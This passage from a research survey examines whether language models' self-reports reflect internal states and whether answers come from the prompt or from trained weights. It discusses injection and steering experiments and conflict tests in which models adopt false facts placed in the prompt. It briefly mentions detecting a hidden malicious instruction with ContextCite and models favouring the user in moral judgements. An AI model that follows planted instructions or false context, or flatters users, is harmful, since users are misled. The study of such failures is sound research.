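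BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g| · L)) Σᵢ Σₗ ψ(hᵢˡ, b)

where g is the generated answer, |g| the number of steps it took, L the number of layers and hᵢˡ the activation at step i and layer l. The function ψ is 1 if the candidate answer b appears in any continuation and 0 if it does not. Belief dominance is therefore the share of activations from which the model can be brought to mention that answer.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues sorted the scores into three groups and asked the model to predict the group from 30 labelled examples. The model did better than chance, and they concluded that models can introspect on their beliefs.

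Singh and colleagues gave simple classifiers only the input vectors for two names, either the two competing answers ("guitar" and "piano") or the subject and the prompt's answer ("Toko Yasuda" and "piano"). This input left out the rest of the prompt, so it gave no indication that the prompt contained a false claim. The table shows accuracy on a test set in which the three groups are equally common.

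| | Llama 3 70B, stored answer | Llama 3 70B, prompt's answer | Gemma 3 27B, stored answer | Gemma 3 27B, prompt's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Always choosing one group** | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| **The model itself** | 47% | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| **Classifier, subject and prompt's answer** | 49% | 51% | 53% | 50% |
| **Classifier, both answers** | 50% | 54% | 52% | 48% |

The classifiers matched or beat the models in every column. They also did so on the original test set, where the groups were not equally common, although the gap for Llama on the prompt's answer was small there (54% for the model against 55% and 57% for the classifiers). Singh and colleagues suspect that the names indicate how often something appears in training text, since models tend to stick more firmly to facts about things that appear there often.

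The comparison was not quite even, however, because Singh and colleagues trained the classifiers on half of the 900 available examples, whereas the model had 30. The result still undermines the original conclusion, because it shows that the names alone contain enough information to predict the labels. But it doesn't show that an observer with 30 examples would have done as well as the model.

As further evidence, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues added a vector for the prompt's answer to the activations, and the model then predicted higher belief dominance for that answer and lower for the stored one. Singh and colleagues reply that if the model estimates belief dominance from the names, an injection that alters its representation of a name would change the estimate too. The injection shows that the representation affects the report, but not that the model is reporting on its beliefs.

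### Can the activations contain information that the text lacks?

Singh and colleagues require a test of privileged access to use labels that depend on the activations in ways nobody could recover from the input alone. In the language of information theory, the label y should share little information with the text t and much with the hidden state h:

I(t; y) is low and I(h; y) is high

Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Taken literally, no unaltered model can meet this criterion. With fixed weights, the text determines the activations, so h = f(t). The researchers compute the label from the activations, so y = g(h). It follows that y = g(f(t)), and the text determines the label as completely as the activations do:

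I(t; y) = I(h; y) = H(y)

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone has seen the text or the activations. If the two labels are equally common, H(y) is one bit, and the text and the activations each supply the whole bit. This is true even of the shuffled labels in the biofeedback experiment, because once the researchers have trained the probe, the text of a new statement determines its label.

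The controls must therefore be testing whether a particular observer can extract the information from the text. The text of a long multiplication problem determines the answer, but someone without time to work it out still won't know it. Limiting the observer's computing power makes the criterion workable. The model must report the labels accurately, and they must be hard for any observer of a specified kind to predict from the text. The condition on computation in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* is a limit of this sort.

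Another fix is to limit what the observer knows about the weights. The activations h depend on both the text t and the weights Θ, so h = f(t, Θ). An observer who doesn't know Θ may be unable to predict the label, no matter how much computing power they have.

Plunkett and colleagues (2025), like Atkinson and colleagues in a later experiment, trained models to choose for fictitious characters with random preferences. They used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. When asked how much each attribute mattered, the trained models gave numbers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the preferences that drove their choices. Without this training, the same models' answers to the same question had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01. Singh and colleagues consider this the most carefully controlled positive result in the field. They add that an observer who could watch the trained models make many choices could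 estimate the preferences from those choices, which is how Plunkett and colleagues measured them. The trained models thus had privileged access compared with an observer who saw only the question, but not necessarily compared with one who also saw many of their choices.

Privileged access is always relative to an observer. A classifier that sees only averaged input vectors is a very weak observer, so if it does as well as the model, the model's success can be explained without a private source of information. If it does worse, that is little evidence of privileged access, because a stronger observer might have matched the model. A claim of privileged access should therefore be tested against strong observers, such as the trained models in Binder and colleagues' experiment.

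Concept injection needs no repair. The researcher decides at random whether to inject, so the activations are

h = f(t) + αvz

where v is the concept vector, α its strength, and z is 1 on injection trials and 0 on the others. The label is now z. The text is identical either way, so I(t; z) is zero for every observer, including one with unlimited computing power and a copy of the weights. The activations do differ, so on a test with equal numbers of both trials they carry the full bit, or very nearly. Singh and colleagues agree that injection experiments meet the condition by design. Their objection to those experiments was that the models could not tell an injection from a strange prompt.

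### Explanations that follow the model's own behaviour

Injection can establish privileged access only to a state that a researcher has put there. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested for privileged access with ordinary prompts. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint attached, such as "Hint: A", and asked whether removing the hint would change its answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. They could check the reply by running the model with and without the hint. They ran similar tests on moral judgements of Reddit posts, where the model tends to favour the person it is talking to, and on refusals, where its response may depend on who the user claims to be. Before any training, the model explained itself correctly in only 14% to 18% of cases.

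Guo and colleagues then trained it on correct explanations of its own behaviour. Such training has a built-in problem. It changes the model's behaviour, so the explanations gradually go out of date. To limit this, they added a penalty for drifting away from the original behaviour:

loss = explanation error + λ × behavioural drift

The penalty reduced the drift but did not eliminate it. The trained model's explanations fitted its current behaviour better than its original behaviour, even though every training example described the original. Where the two differed, the explanations matched the current behaviour 79% of the time on the hint task, 82% on the moral judgements and 63% on refusals. When Guo and colleagues left out the penalty, the behaviour drifted much further and the explanations fitted the original behaviour better.

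Guo and colleagues tested whether the model's new behaviour was just easier to explain. As an outside observer, they used a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B, trained directly on the changed model's behaviour and explanations. The copy explained the changed model correctly 78.5% of the time, while the changed model explained itself correctly about 88% of the time, even though the changed model's own training examples were out of date. This largely answers Song and colleagues' objection to Binder and colleagues, because here the observer started out as the same network.

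Guo and colleagues also replaced some or all of the training examples with explanations of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour, which agreed with Qwen's in only 53% of cases. As before, they kept Qwen's behaviour close to the original. Even when all the examples described Llama's behaviour, Qwen's explanations matched its own behaviour better than they matched Llama's, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

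Self-simulation would explain much of this. The question includes the whole problem, so the model can work out what it would answer without the hint. If most training examples agree with what the model would do, it can easily match them by reusing the machinery that produces its answers. The model would then give its own answer even where the example has a different one. Consistent with this, when Guo and colleagues controlled how often the examples agreed with the model's current behaviour, the effect appeared at 70% agreement and disappeared at 60%. The Llama result doesn't fit well with that threshold, and neither does another finding, which they flag as counter-evidence. Training in larger steps made the model drift further from the behaviour in its examples, but widened the advantage.

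Activation patching gives more direct support. Guo and colleagues swapped activations between questions and measured how much each swap shifted the model's answer and how much it shifted the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89 in the trained model, 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 in the original. These correlations are for answers the model gave with the hint present. For answers without the hint, which the explanation has to state, the swaps shifted answer and explanation together in only one direction of patching, and Guo and colleagues don't know why.

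They also trained the model to answer nonsense questions about invented subjects, but gave it no explanations of how hints affected those answers. The model correctly explained its behaviour on these questions 90.5% of the time. A second model, which had the same training in explanation but was not trained on the nonsense questions, explained the first model's behaviour no better than chance.

Singh and colleagues argue that findings of this kind need not involve anything like introspection in the psychological sense. In their view, a model's advantage in explaining itself follows from the architecture, because the model computes in its own representational space while an outsider has to translate. This argument is weaker against Guo and colleagues' observer, which began with the same weights and so had little to translate. But self-simulation doesn't require inspecting internal states either,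 and Guo and colleagues do not claim that their models have metacognitive awareness.

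## Does the report follow the internal state or the surrounding prompt?

Injection experiments keep the text fixed and change the model's internal state. Researchers can also do the reverse, changing the text around the question while keeping the state the model is asked about fixed. If the report depends on that state, it should stay the same, unless the new text also changed the state.

### Two mechanisms that give the same answers

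Konrad, in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), contrasts two ways in which a model might produce a report R:

grounded: R = g(H, C, D, ε)

prompt-bound: R = φ(C, D, label, η)

H is the internal state under some intervention, such as an injection of joy. C is the prompt, D is the set of examples it includes, and the label is the prompt's name for the intervention, here the word "joy". The terms ε and η are random noise. A grounded report can depend on the prompt, but it must also change when H changes and the prompt stays the same. A prompt-bound report depends on the prompt, its examples and the word "joy", and changing H while these stay the same has no effect on it.

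Konrad argues that accuracy alone can't show whether a model's reports follow its internal state or the prompt. Suppose a grounded model under an injection of joy answers a question with "cheerful" 70% of the time and "calm" 30% of the time. A prompt-bound model could draw a random number between 0 and 1 and answer "cheerful" whenever the number is below 0.7. With a suitable cut-off for each prompt, it would give each answer as often as the grounded model and be exactly as accurate. Their answer rates would differ only if a researcher changed the internal state and kept the prompt the same.

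The argument shows that the report can always be explained by the prompt alone when each prompt is paired with only one internal state. It doesn't apply to Lindsey's detection experiment, which used the same prompt with and without an injection.

### Showing the model the wrong examples

Konrad tested three open models from 2024, using vectors for joy, anger, fear and calm. Each trial paired a target emotion, which the question named, with a different source emotion, which supplied misleading examples. Konrad combined each of the 12 possible target-source pairs with 20 wordings of "How do you feel right now?", giving 240 rows per condition.

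In each row, Konrad recorded the model's answers when it was steered towards the target emotion and towards the source emotion. Konrad then turned the steering off and asked the model to predict the exact answer it would give under the target emotion. Some prompts first showed examples of the model's earlier answers, all produced under the source emotion but not labelled as such. For example, a question about joy might follow four answers produced under anger.

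The measure, called source pull, compares the prediction R with the two recorded answers:

Δσ = S(R, Yσ) − S(R, Yτ)

Here Yσ is the answer under the source emotion, Yτ is the answer under the target emotion, and S measures the word overlap between two texts. S is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts, counting each word once per text and ignoring very short words, common function words and general emotion words. A positive score means the prediction is closer to the wrong emotion's answer.

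| | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **No examples** | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| **Four wrong examples** | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |
| **Structured reply, examples unlabelled** | +0.012 | +0.053 | +0.067 |
| **Structured reply, examples labelled correctly** | −0.002 | −0.016 | +0.010 |
| **Structured reply, examples labelled falsely** | −0.010 | +0.094 | +0.041 |

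The wrong examples moved all three models towards the wrong emotion. The effect depended on the content of the example answers, since replacing each answer with a placeholder removed nearly all of the effect in Gemma and reversed it in the other two models.

In the last three rows, the model had to fill in a structured reply, so they can be compared with each other but not with the first two. All three use the same example answers. When the prompt correctly attributed these answers to the source emotion, the pull was close to zero. When it falsely attributed them to the target emotion, Gemma and Llama moved towards the examples again. But the correct prompt also told the model to ignore the examples' content, while the false one told it to use that content, so the label wasn't the only difference. Changing only the introductory sentence had a smaller effect. Gemma went from −0.017 with a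 correct label to +0.026 with a false one, Llama went from +0.004 to +0.033, and Qwen hardly moved.

All of these shifts are small. The answer a model actually gave under the target emotion scores between −0.75 and −0.96, while predictions made without examples score about −0.02, which is barely closer to the right answer than to the wrong one. Since the models were barely accurate without examples, the wrong examples could not displace an accurate report.

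The word count is also a crude measure. In a row that *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* presents as representative, Llama's prediction scores +0.087 towards anger. The prediction begins "I'm functioning within predetermined parameters", and the anger answer begins "I'm a computer program". The only words the two texts share are "I'm" and "and", so the score seems to come from "I'm", unless the scoring also matches "process" with "processing".

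The most important limit is that the reporting model is not steered. It is asked about joy while nobody is injecting joy, so H exists only in a separate run that can't affect the model's prediction. Konrad recognises this and therefore defines grounding by whether the report varies with H, not by whether it is computed from H. The task is closer to Binder and colleagues' self-prediction than to a report on a present state. A model that doesn't know how steering affects it would sensibly rely on examples presented as its own answers. The experiment shows that examples influence such predictions, but it can't show that a steered model would ignore its own state.

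### Varying the prompt while the model is steered

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* had already kept the injection identical across seven versions of Lindsey's question when Konrad wrote that existing tests score accuracy in a single prompt. The model that received the injection also gave the report. Qwen3-235B and Gemma 3 27B both still detected injections at a moderate rate, without false alarms, when the prompt wrongly said that 20% of trials had injections instead of half. A rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen. When the question didn't mention injections and asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, both models detected fewer injections and raised more false alarms.

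The prompt clearly affected the reports, but the injection did too. This fits Konrad's definition of a grounded report, which allows the prompt some influence. Requiring a report never to change with the prompt would be too strict, since even a person in pain may describe the pain differently to a doctor and to a child.

It is also hard to change only one thing about a prompt. Qwen reported early-layer injections far more often when asked about itself than when asked about another model, and Lederman and Mahowald had taken this as evidence that it has direct access to its own state. But the question about the other model was longer, because it included a transcript of the conversation. When they made the questions about Qwen itself equally long, its detection rate for early-layer injections was just as low, and they concluded that length explained the gap. This removes one of their main reasons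 for thinking that the model was not simply being pushed towards "yes".

### Is the prompt stronger than steering?

In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) varied both the prompt and the activations in the same experiment. The prompt told Llama 3.1 70B to make 1,000 numbered observations of what happened when it processed the question "what are you?", and to invent words for anything it found. A neutral version left open whether there was anything to find, while a deflationary version told the model it was statistical pattern-matching "with no interiority".

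In half of the runs, Dadfar also added a vector meant to represent self-examination. It came from the difference between the activations on the word "glint" when a model described its own processing and when it described light on a lake. The table shows how many words such as "loop", "shimmer" and "pulse" the model used per 1,000 characters. Each condition had 50 runs, but the average for the neutral steered condition leaves out nine in which the model got stuck repeating itself.

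| | Neutral prompt | Deflationary prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Not steered** | 13.84 | 10.50 |
| **Steered** | 16.59 | 13.55 |

Dadfar concludes that the prompt had about twice the effect of steering, with d = −1.17 for the deflationary prompt and 0.59 for steering. Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual runs. In the table's raw counts, the prompt lowers the count by 3.34 and steering raises it by 2.75 or 3.05, so the prompt's effect is only about 15% larger. Most of the gap in d arises because the runs in the steering comparison were more spread out. Dadfar also chose a steering strength that gave reliable output, and a stronger setting produced higher peaks. The figures therefore don't support a general claim that prompts matter more than internal states.

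It is also unclear how the prompt had its effect. Dadfar suggests a "permission gate", in which the model generates introspective content and the prompt determines how much of it reaches the output. But before the model had written anything, the deflationary prompt activated the self-examination direction less than the neutral prompt did (0.008 against 0.019), so it may have weakened the state itself and not just the model's readiness to report it.

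Counting introspective words can't show whether they are accurate, so Dadfar compared the words with the model's activations during each run. In 50 unsteered runs, the model used more words like "loop" when the size of its activations was more similar from one token to the next (a correlation of 0.44). In 25 runs about external subjects such as roller coasters, the correlation was 0.05. Dadfar takes the contrast as evidence that the words track the model's processing only when it is examining itself. But with samples this small, the difference could be due to chance. The word "pull", the prompt's term for each observation, also had a correlation of 0.40, even though nobody would read it as a description of activations.

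### Changing who is speaking and what is ascribed

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) studied how framing affects the answers of small open models and where those answers came from in training. The models were versions of Pythia and OLMo 2 with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters. Their developers had published copies saved at many stages of training.

Šekrst put ten questions about inner life into five frames and collected 25 answers for each combination. The plain frame asked only the question. The negated frame first told the model that it had no inner life. The other three put the question to a chatbot in a story, asked what had produced a quoted sentence, or reported that someone had questioned the model. The finished OLMo assistant denied having an inner life in 58.8% of answers in the plain frame, 92.0% in the negated frame and 2.4% in the quotation frame.

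The last figure is unsurprising, because the quotation frame isn't a question about the model. The 33.2-point difference between the plain and negated frames is more informative, since the model gets the same question in both. Removing the chat template (the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak) had an even larger effect, reducing denials in the negated frame from 92.0% to 48.8%.

Šekrst also measured the probability that the models assigned to sentences such as "I feel anxious today", "You feel anxious today" and "I run on GPUs today", without asking the models to answer anything. The second sentence changes who has the feeling, and the third changes what "I" is said to do. Before the assistant training, OLMo assigned slightly higher probability to feelings with "I" than with someone else (a difference of 0.15 in average log probability). After training on example dialogues,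 the difference reversed to −0.36. The dialogues also contained relatively fewer first-person statements of this kind, but the changes in word frequency did not predict which sentences shifted most. That test used only seven sentences, and Šekrst draws no conclusion about whether the model has a representation of itself.

The origin of the denials is clearer. The phrase "as an AI language model" never appears in the 383 billion tokens of Pythia's training text. It appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close proxy for OLMo's original training text, but 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues. After training on those dialogues, OLMo's probability of completing "As an AI language model, I don't have" with "feelings" rose from 0.1% to 25%. Šekrst argues that a trained denial is therefore no better evidence about the model than a trained claim to be conscious.

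This explains the wording of the reports but, as Šekrst acknowledges, does not rule out that an internal state also contributes to them. People also learn their words for feelings from others. Šekrst did not alter any internal state, and tested models far smaller than those that have shown some ability to detect injections.

### A steady report can still be ungrounded

Šekrst treats stability across frames as necessary but not sufficient for a report to count as evidence about a model's inner states. Training can produce a stable answer as easily as an unstable one. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, gave a questionnaire to 206 open models and found the results stable over eight months (r = 0.93). But they attribute the models' self-descriptions to training that encourages claims of warmth and meaning and suppresses claims of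 experiences considered unsafe.

Stability counts in a report's favour only if the report also changes when the internal state does. In the main experiment of the pain study, *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Qwen2.5-32B without its adapter reported no change all 17,640 times, with or without an injection. Its reports were perfectly stable but did not depend on the state.

### Did the prompt change the state?

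A report that changes with the prompt is equally hard to interpret. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, an impossible data-entry task. With every action, the model had to rate its distress from 1 to 7. It could also use a tool that was described as resetting its "internal processing state" but had no effect on the task. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by just over a point on average. A neutral tool for checking the system's status had a smaller effect. In two of the four models, the reset tool's effect persisted even when they were told to ignore language like its description.

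Szeider offers two explanations. The model's state may have stayed the same while its report followed the tool's description. Or the description may have changed the state, and the report followed that change. The second would resemble a placebo, which can reduce a patient's pain so that the patient's report of less pain is true. Szeider concludes that the ratings are unreliable evidence of progress on the task either way, but that behaviour alone can't show which explanation is right.

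Telling them apart requires a measurement of the state under both prompts. If the state is the same and the report differs, the prompt must have affected the report by another route. If the state differs too, a researcher can keep the new prompt, set the state back to its earlier value and ask again. For a rating R that depends on the prompt and a state s, the total change divides into two parts:

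R(new, s₂) − R(old, s₁) = [R(new, s₂) − R(new, s₁)] + [R(new, s₁) − R(old, s₁)]

The first bracket is the part of the change that goes through the state, and the second is the rest. Suppose a model rates its distress at 5 before it uses the tool and 3 afterwards. If restoring the earlier state raises the rating from 3 to 4, half of the two-point drop went through the state. If the rating stays at 3, none did, and if it returns to 5, all of it did. Dadfar's steered runs with the deflationary prompt come close to this design because steering raised the count almost to its level under the neutral prompt. But Dadfar did not set the steering to match the difference between the two prompts.

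*TEMPER* (2026) rewrote 900 maths problems in emotional language and found that this changed the final-layer activations of four open models three to four times as much as neutral rewording did. But the activations may only represent the emotion in the text, without the model being in any corresponding state. To establish that it is, a researcher would need to show that the measured pattern affects the model's behaviour beyond its description of the text.

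Ferrara's text-only control in the pain study makes the opposite comparison by keeping the transcript the same and removing the injected state. The 7B and 8B models chose the same category as before in 98.7% to 100% of paired reports. Those reports followed the text, but most of them stated that nothing had changed, so the agreement partly reflects a fixed tendency to give that answer.

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) found that the internal state had more influence. They used probes to measure four states, including happiness and interest, in eight open models, and asked the models to rate the same states from 0 to 9. They measured both before and after the question, because asking it changes the state. With the conversation unchanged, steering along a probe's direction moved the rating the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But a rating was more closely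 related to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32. A model's rating of its happiness may therefore depend on its internal state without measuring happiness in particular.

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) found the same problem with a vector intended to represent a model's belief that it is conscious. In Qwen3.5-9B, the difference between adding and subtracting the vector was 3.5 points on a ten-point scale for claims such as having feelings, and 3.4 points for plainly false claims such as holding a passport or a driver's licence.

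## Did a factual answer come from the prompt or from the trained weights?

A model asked for the capital of France can answer "Paris" because training stored the fact in its weights, or because a document in the prompt contains it. The answer looks the same either way. Here "internal" means the weights and "external" means the prompt.

Researchers can test whether an answer came from the prompt or the trained weights by adding a false fact to the prompt and keeping the question the same. If a model is given "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?", the answer "Rome" came from the prompt and "Paris" came from the weights. The model only has to answer a question about France, so the test doesn't require it to report where its answer came from.

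Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created such conflicts automatically by entity substitution. They took a question and a passage that answers it, then replaced every mention of the answer (a name, date or number) with another of the same type. For example, they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917. As a control, they replaced some names with aliases, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", which changes the wording without creating a conflict.

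They kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated a memorisation ratio:

M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which the model still gives the original answer, and pₛ is the share on which it gives the substitute. A model that gives the original on 20% of questions, the substitute on 50% and something else on 30% has a ratio of 20/(20 + 50), or 0.29. The ratio excludes answers that match neither, which were often a large share. The models tested were versions of Google's T5. They rarely gave the substitute more than half the time, and larger models had higher ratios.

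Ignoring the passage was sometimes reasonable because the rest of the text still described a war with Germany. When the researchers looked for the answers themselves, they chose the substitute in 82% of the altered passages and the original answer in 91% of the unaltered ones.

A model may have a low ratio because it never learned the fact, rather than because it follows its prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, checked for this by also asking questions without any false claim. When the prompt included a false claim about who wrote a book, some smaller models almost never gave the stored answer, but they couldn't name the author without the claim either.

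### Measuring dependence on context

Counting answers misses smaller effects. A false claim that lowers the probability of "Paris" from 99% to 60% has clearly influenced the model, but "Paris" is still the most likely answer. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two measures that use all the probabilities. The persuasion score measures how far one context c shifts the answers to a question q:

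ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) log [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

The sum runs over all possible answers a, and p(a | q) is an answer's probability averaged over all the contexts in the test. The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score across those contexts:

χ(q) = Σ꜀ p(c) ψ(c, q)

This equals the mutual information between context and answer. It is zero if the context makes no difference, and it reaches its maximum, the total uncertainty about the answer, when the context completely determines the answer.

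Suppose a researcher uses four contexts equally often. One claims that the capital of France is Rome, and the other three are about baking. After the false claim, the model answers "Rome" 80% of the time and "Paris" 20% of the time. After the others, it always answers "Paris". On average, then, it answers "Rome" 20% of the time and "Paris" 80% of the time. With natural logarithms, the persuasion score of the false claim is

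0.8 log(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.8) = 0.832

Each baking text scores log(1/0.8) = 0.223, so the susceptibility score is (0.832 + 3 × 0.223)/4 = 0.375. The maximum here is 0.500, so the context accounts for three-quarters of the uncertainty about the answer.

The baking texts score above zero even if the model would have answered "Paris" with no context, because the average they are compared with includes the model's answers after the false claim. Both scores therefore depend on which contexts the researcher chooses.

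Du and colleagues tested Pythia models on 122 kinds of fact. Contexts were usually more persuasive when they mentioned the subject of the question, and in the model they studied most closely, context swayed answers about familiar subjects less. But the persuasion score was an imperfect guide to whether a model adopted the context's answer. Contexts whose answer the model adopted had significantly higher scores for 59% of the kinds of fact when the questions were open, and for only 34% when they were yes-or-no.

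One possible reason is that the score counts any shift in the probabilities, even one away from what the context claims. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces a targeted persuasion score, which instead measures how far a context moves the answers towards a chosen target.

The trained weights may not favour a single answer. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between the prompt and the model's trained knowledge from conflicts within that knowledge, which arise when training texts contradict each other about a fact.

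### When do current models follow the prompt?

The models that Longpre and colleagues tested often ignored the passage, but models in a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues followed fluent false passages about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) that the quality of the false text explains this difference, and that other disagreements between studies arise because researchers put models in different situations.

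Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 questions, such as who directed a particular film. When one false sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Four of the five models still followed the false sentence at least 94% of the time on the most popular third of subjects, so lack of knowledge does not explain the result.

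In another condition, the false sentence came after the model's own answer in the conversation and was introduced by "New source disagrees." Claude now followed the false sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. A model could repeat its earlier answer from the context without retrieving the fact from its weights again, so these rates don't show that the models relied more on their weights. The better evidence that the weights mattered is that all five models resisted the false sentence more when the subject was popular. The earlier answer was in the context for obscure subjects too, so its presence alone can't explain the difference.

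Instructions had an even larger effect. The models nearly always followed the false sentence when told to rely only on the document. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model.

Fouilhé and colleagues found that much smaller changes in wording can have as large an effect. They tested 31 open models on false claims about capitals. Changing only the form of the question, for example from "Q: What is the capital of…" to "Of course, the capital of… is", shifted the rate at which a model gave the stored answer by up to 95 percentage points. Placing a paragraph about plant cells between the false claim and the question raised one Pythia model's rate of following the claim from 29% to 93%. Similar filler lowered the rate in some other models.

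Larger models generally relied more on stored knowledge, but further training had no consistent effect. Compared with the base models, the instruction-trained versions of Ministral 3 gave the stored answer 20.9 percentage points more often, and the reasoning versions 5.0 percentage points less often. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context is not a stable property of a model. How often a model follows the context therefore has to be reported for a particular prompt.

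This matters for retrieval systems, which search for documents and add them to the prompt. Jin and Harrasse, in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, point out that a model in such a system should follow the documents, while a model in an ordinary conversation should correct a user's mistakes. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts between the prompt and stored knowledge had little effect on performance in tasks that need little knowledge but substantially reduced it in tasks that need a lot. It also warns that stored knowledge may bias a model that grades other models' answers.

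### Can stored knowledge help without supplying the answer?

A conflict test detects the influence of the weights only when they supply an answer that competes with the prompt's. But the weights might also make a text easier for the model to work with. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues tested this in *MemoReason* (2026) with 100 Wikipedia excerpts on well-known subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and 12 questions about each. They made ten fictitious versions of every excerpt by replacing the names, dates and numbers, following rules that kept the text coherent. For example, if the original reports nine injured, five dead and fourteen casualties in total, the new numbers must also add up.

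All nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did worse on the fictitious versions when the questions required reasoning and the answers had changed. The largest fall for any type of question was 15.7 percentage points. The models rarely answered with the real name or date, which they should often have done if they had skipped the reasoning and recalled stored answers. Some models also did worse on the fictitious versions of reasoning questions whose answers had not changed, even though recalling the stored answer would have helped.

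Familiarity seems to help the models use the text in the prompt. Invented names may also be harder to process for reasons unrelated to stored facts, such as being split into more tokens. Either way, an answer can come from the document and still depend on what the model learned in training.

### Where the two answers compete

Early work on how models settle such conflicts used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave it prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In 96% of 10,000 cases, the model ranked the supplied word ("Google") above the true one ("Apple"). They converted each attention head's output into word scores to see which answer it scored higher.

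A few heads in the later layers copied the supplied word. Two others accounted for about 70% of the opposition to it. These two also attended mainly to "Google", but they lowered its score, with little sign that they raised the score of "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the supplied word by five, the true answer won in 50% of cases instead of 4%. So the stored answer may win partly because of how the model processes the prompt.

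The details may not apply to newer models. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, but found much less specialisation among attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B.

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for a mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B that selects between the prompt and the trained weights, regardless of what the two answers are. They trained the model on false claims, each followed by a question and an instruction either to ignore the context or to rely only on it. When two prompts differed only in that instruction, patching attention outputs from one into the other at layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. The answer appeared only around layer 24, which suggests that the model selects a source before it retrieves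 the answer.

At layer 16, they found a single direction that controls the choice. Their intervention replaces the part of the activation h that lies along this direction u, and leaves the rest alone:

h′ = h − (u·h)u + cu

The vector u has length one. Setting c to 6 makes the model follow the context, and setting it to −6 makes it use stored knowledge. With the written instruction removed, a question counted as a success only if the model gave the right answer at both settings. The model succeeded on 83% of questions, compared with 95% when it had written instructions instead. The prompt and the weights were the same at both settings, so changing c must have switched the source of the answer.

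The same direction worked on 73% of questions in the standard chat version of the model, which had not had the special training. This suggests the training did not create the mechanism. But the researchers found the direction by contrasting explicit instructions, so it may be less relevant to how a model chooses without being told which source to use. The method also worked better when the model could copy the answer than when it had to infer it from the context.

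### Which sentence did the answer depend on?

A document in the prompt may contain hundreds of sentences. To find the ones that influenced an answer, researchers can remove parts of the context and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. Removing one sentence at a time requires a separate run for each. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduced the number of runs by removing random sets of sentences. They calculated the probability p of the original answer each time and fitted a simple model to the results:

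log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is not, wᵢ is that sentence's score, and b is a constant. The fitting procedure sets most scores to zero because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. When the researchers hid a malicious instruction in the context, the method ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

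A sentence can influence an answer without supporting it. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false statement as a result, ContextCite should give that sentence a high score, even though it doesn't support the statement.

Random removal also handles repetition better than removing one sentence at a time. Suppose two sentences state that Paris is the capital, and a model without stored knowledge needs only one of them. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so both appear irrelevant. With random removal, both are missing in a quarter of the runs. If the log-odds on the left of the formula are 4 when at least one sentence is present and 0 when neither is, they average 4 with the first sentence and 2 without it. Each sentence therefore gets a score of about 2.

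### When the prompt and the weights agree

The same problem arises when one of the two copies of a fact is in the weights. Random removal doesn't help here, because ContextCite can remove every sentence about Paris from the prompt but can't remove what the model learned in training. The table shows the answer when either source is enough by itself.

| | Fact in the prompt | Fact not in the prompt |
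| --- | --- | --- |
| **Fact in the weights** | "Paris" | "Paris" |
| **Fact not in the weights** | "Paris" | No reliable answer |

Starting from the top left cell, removing either source leaves the answer unchanged. Only removing both reveals that the answer depended on anything.

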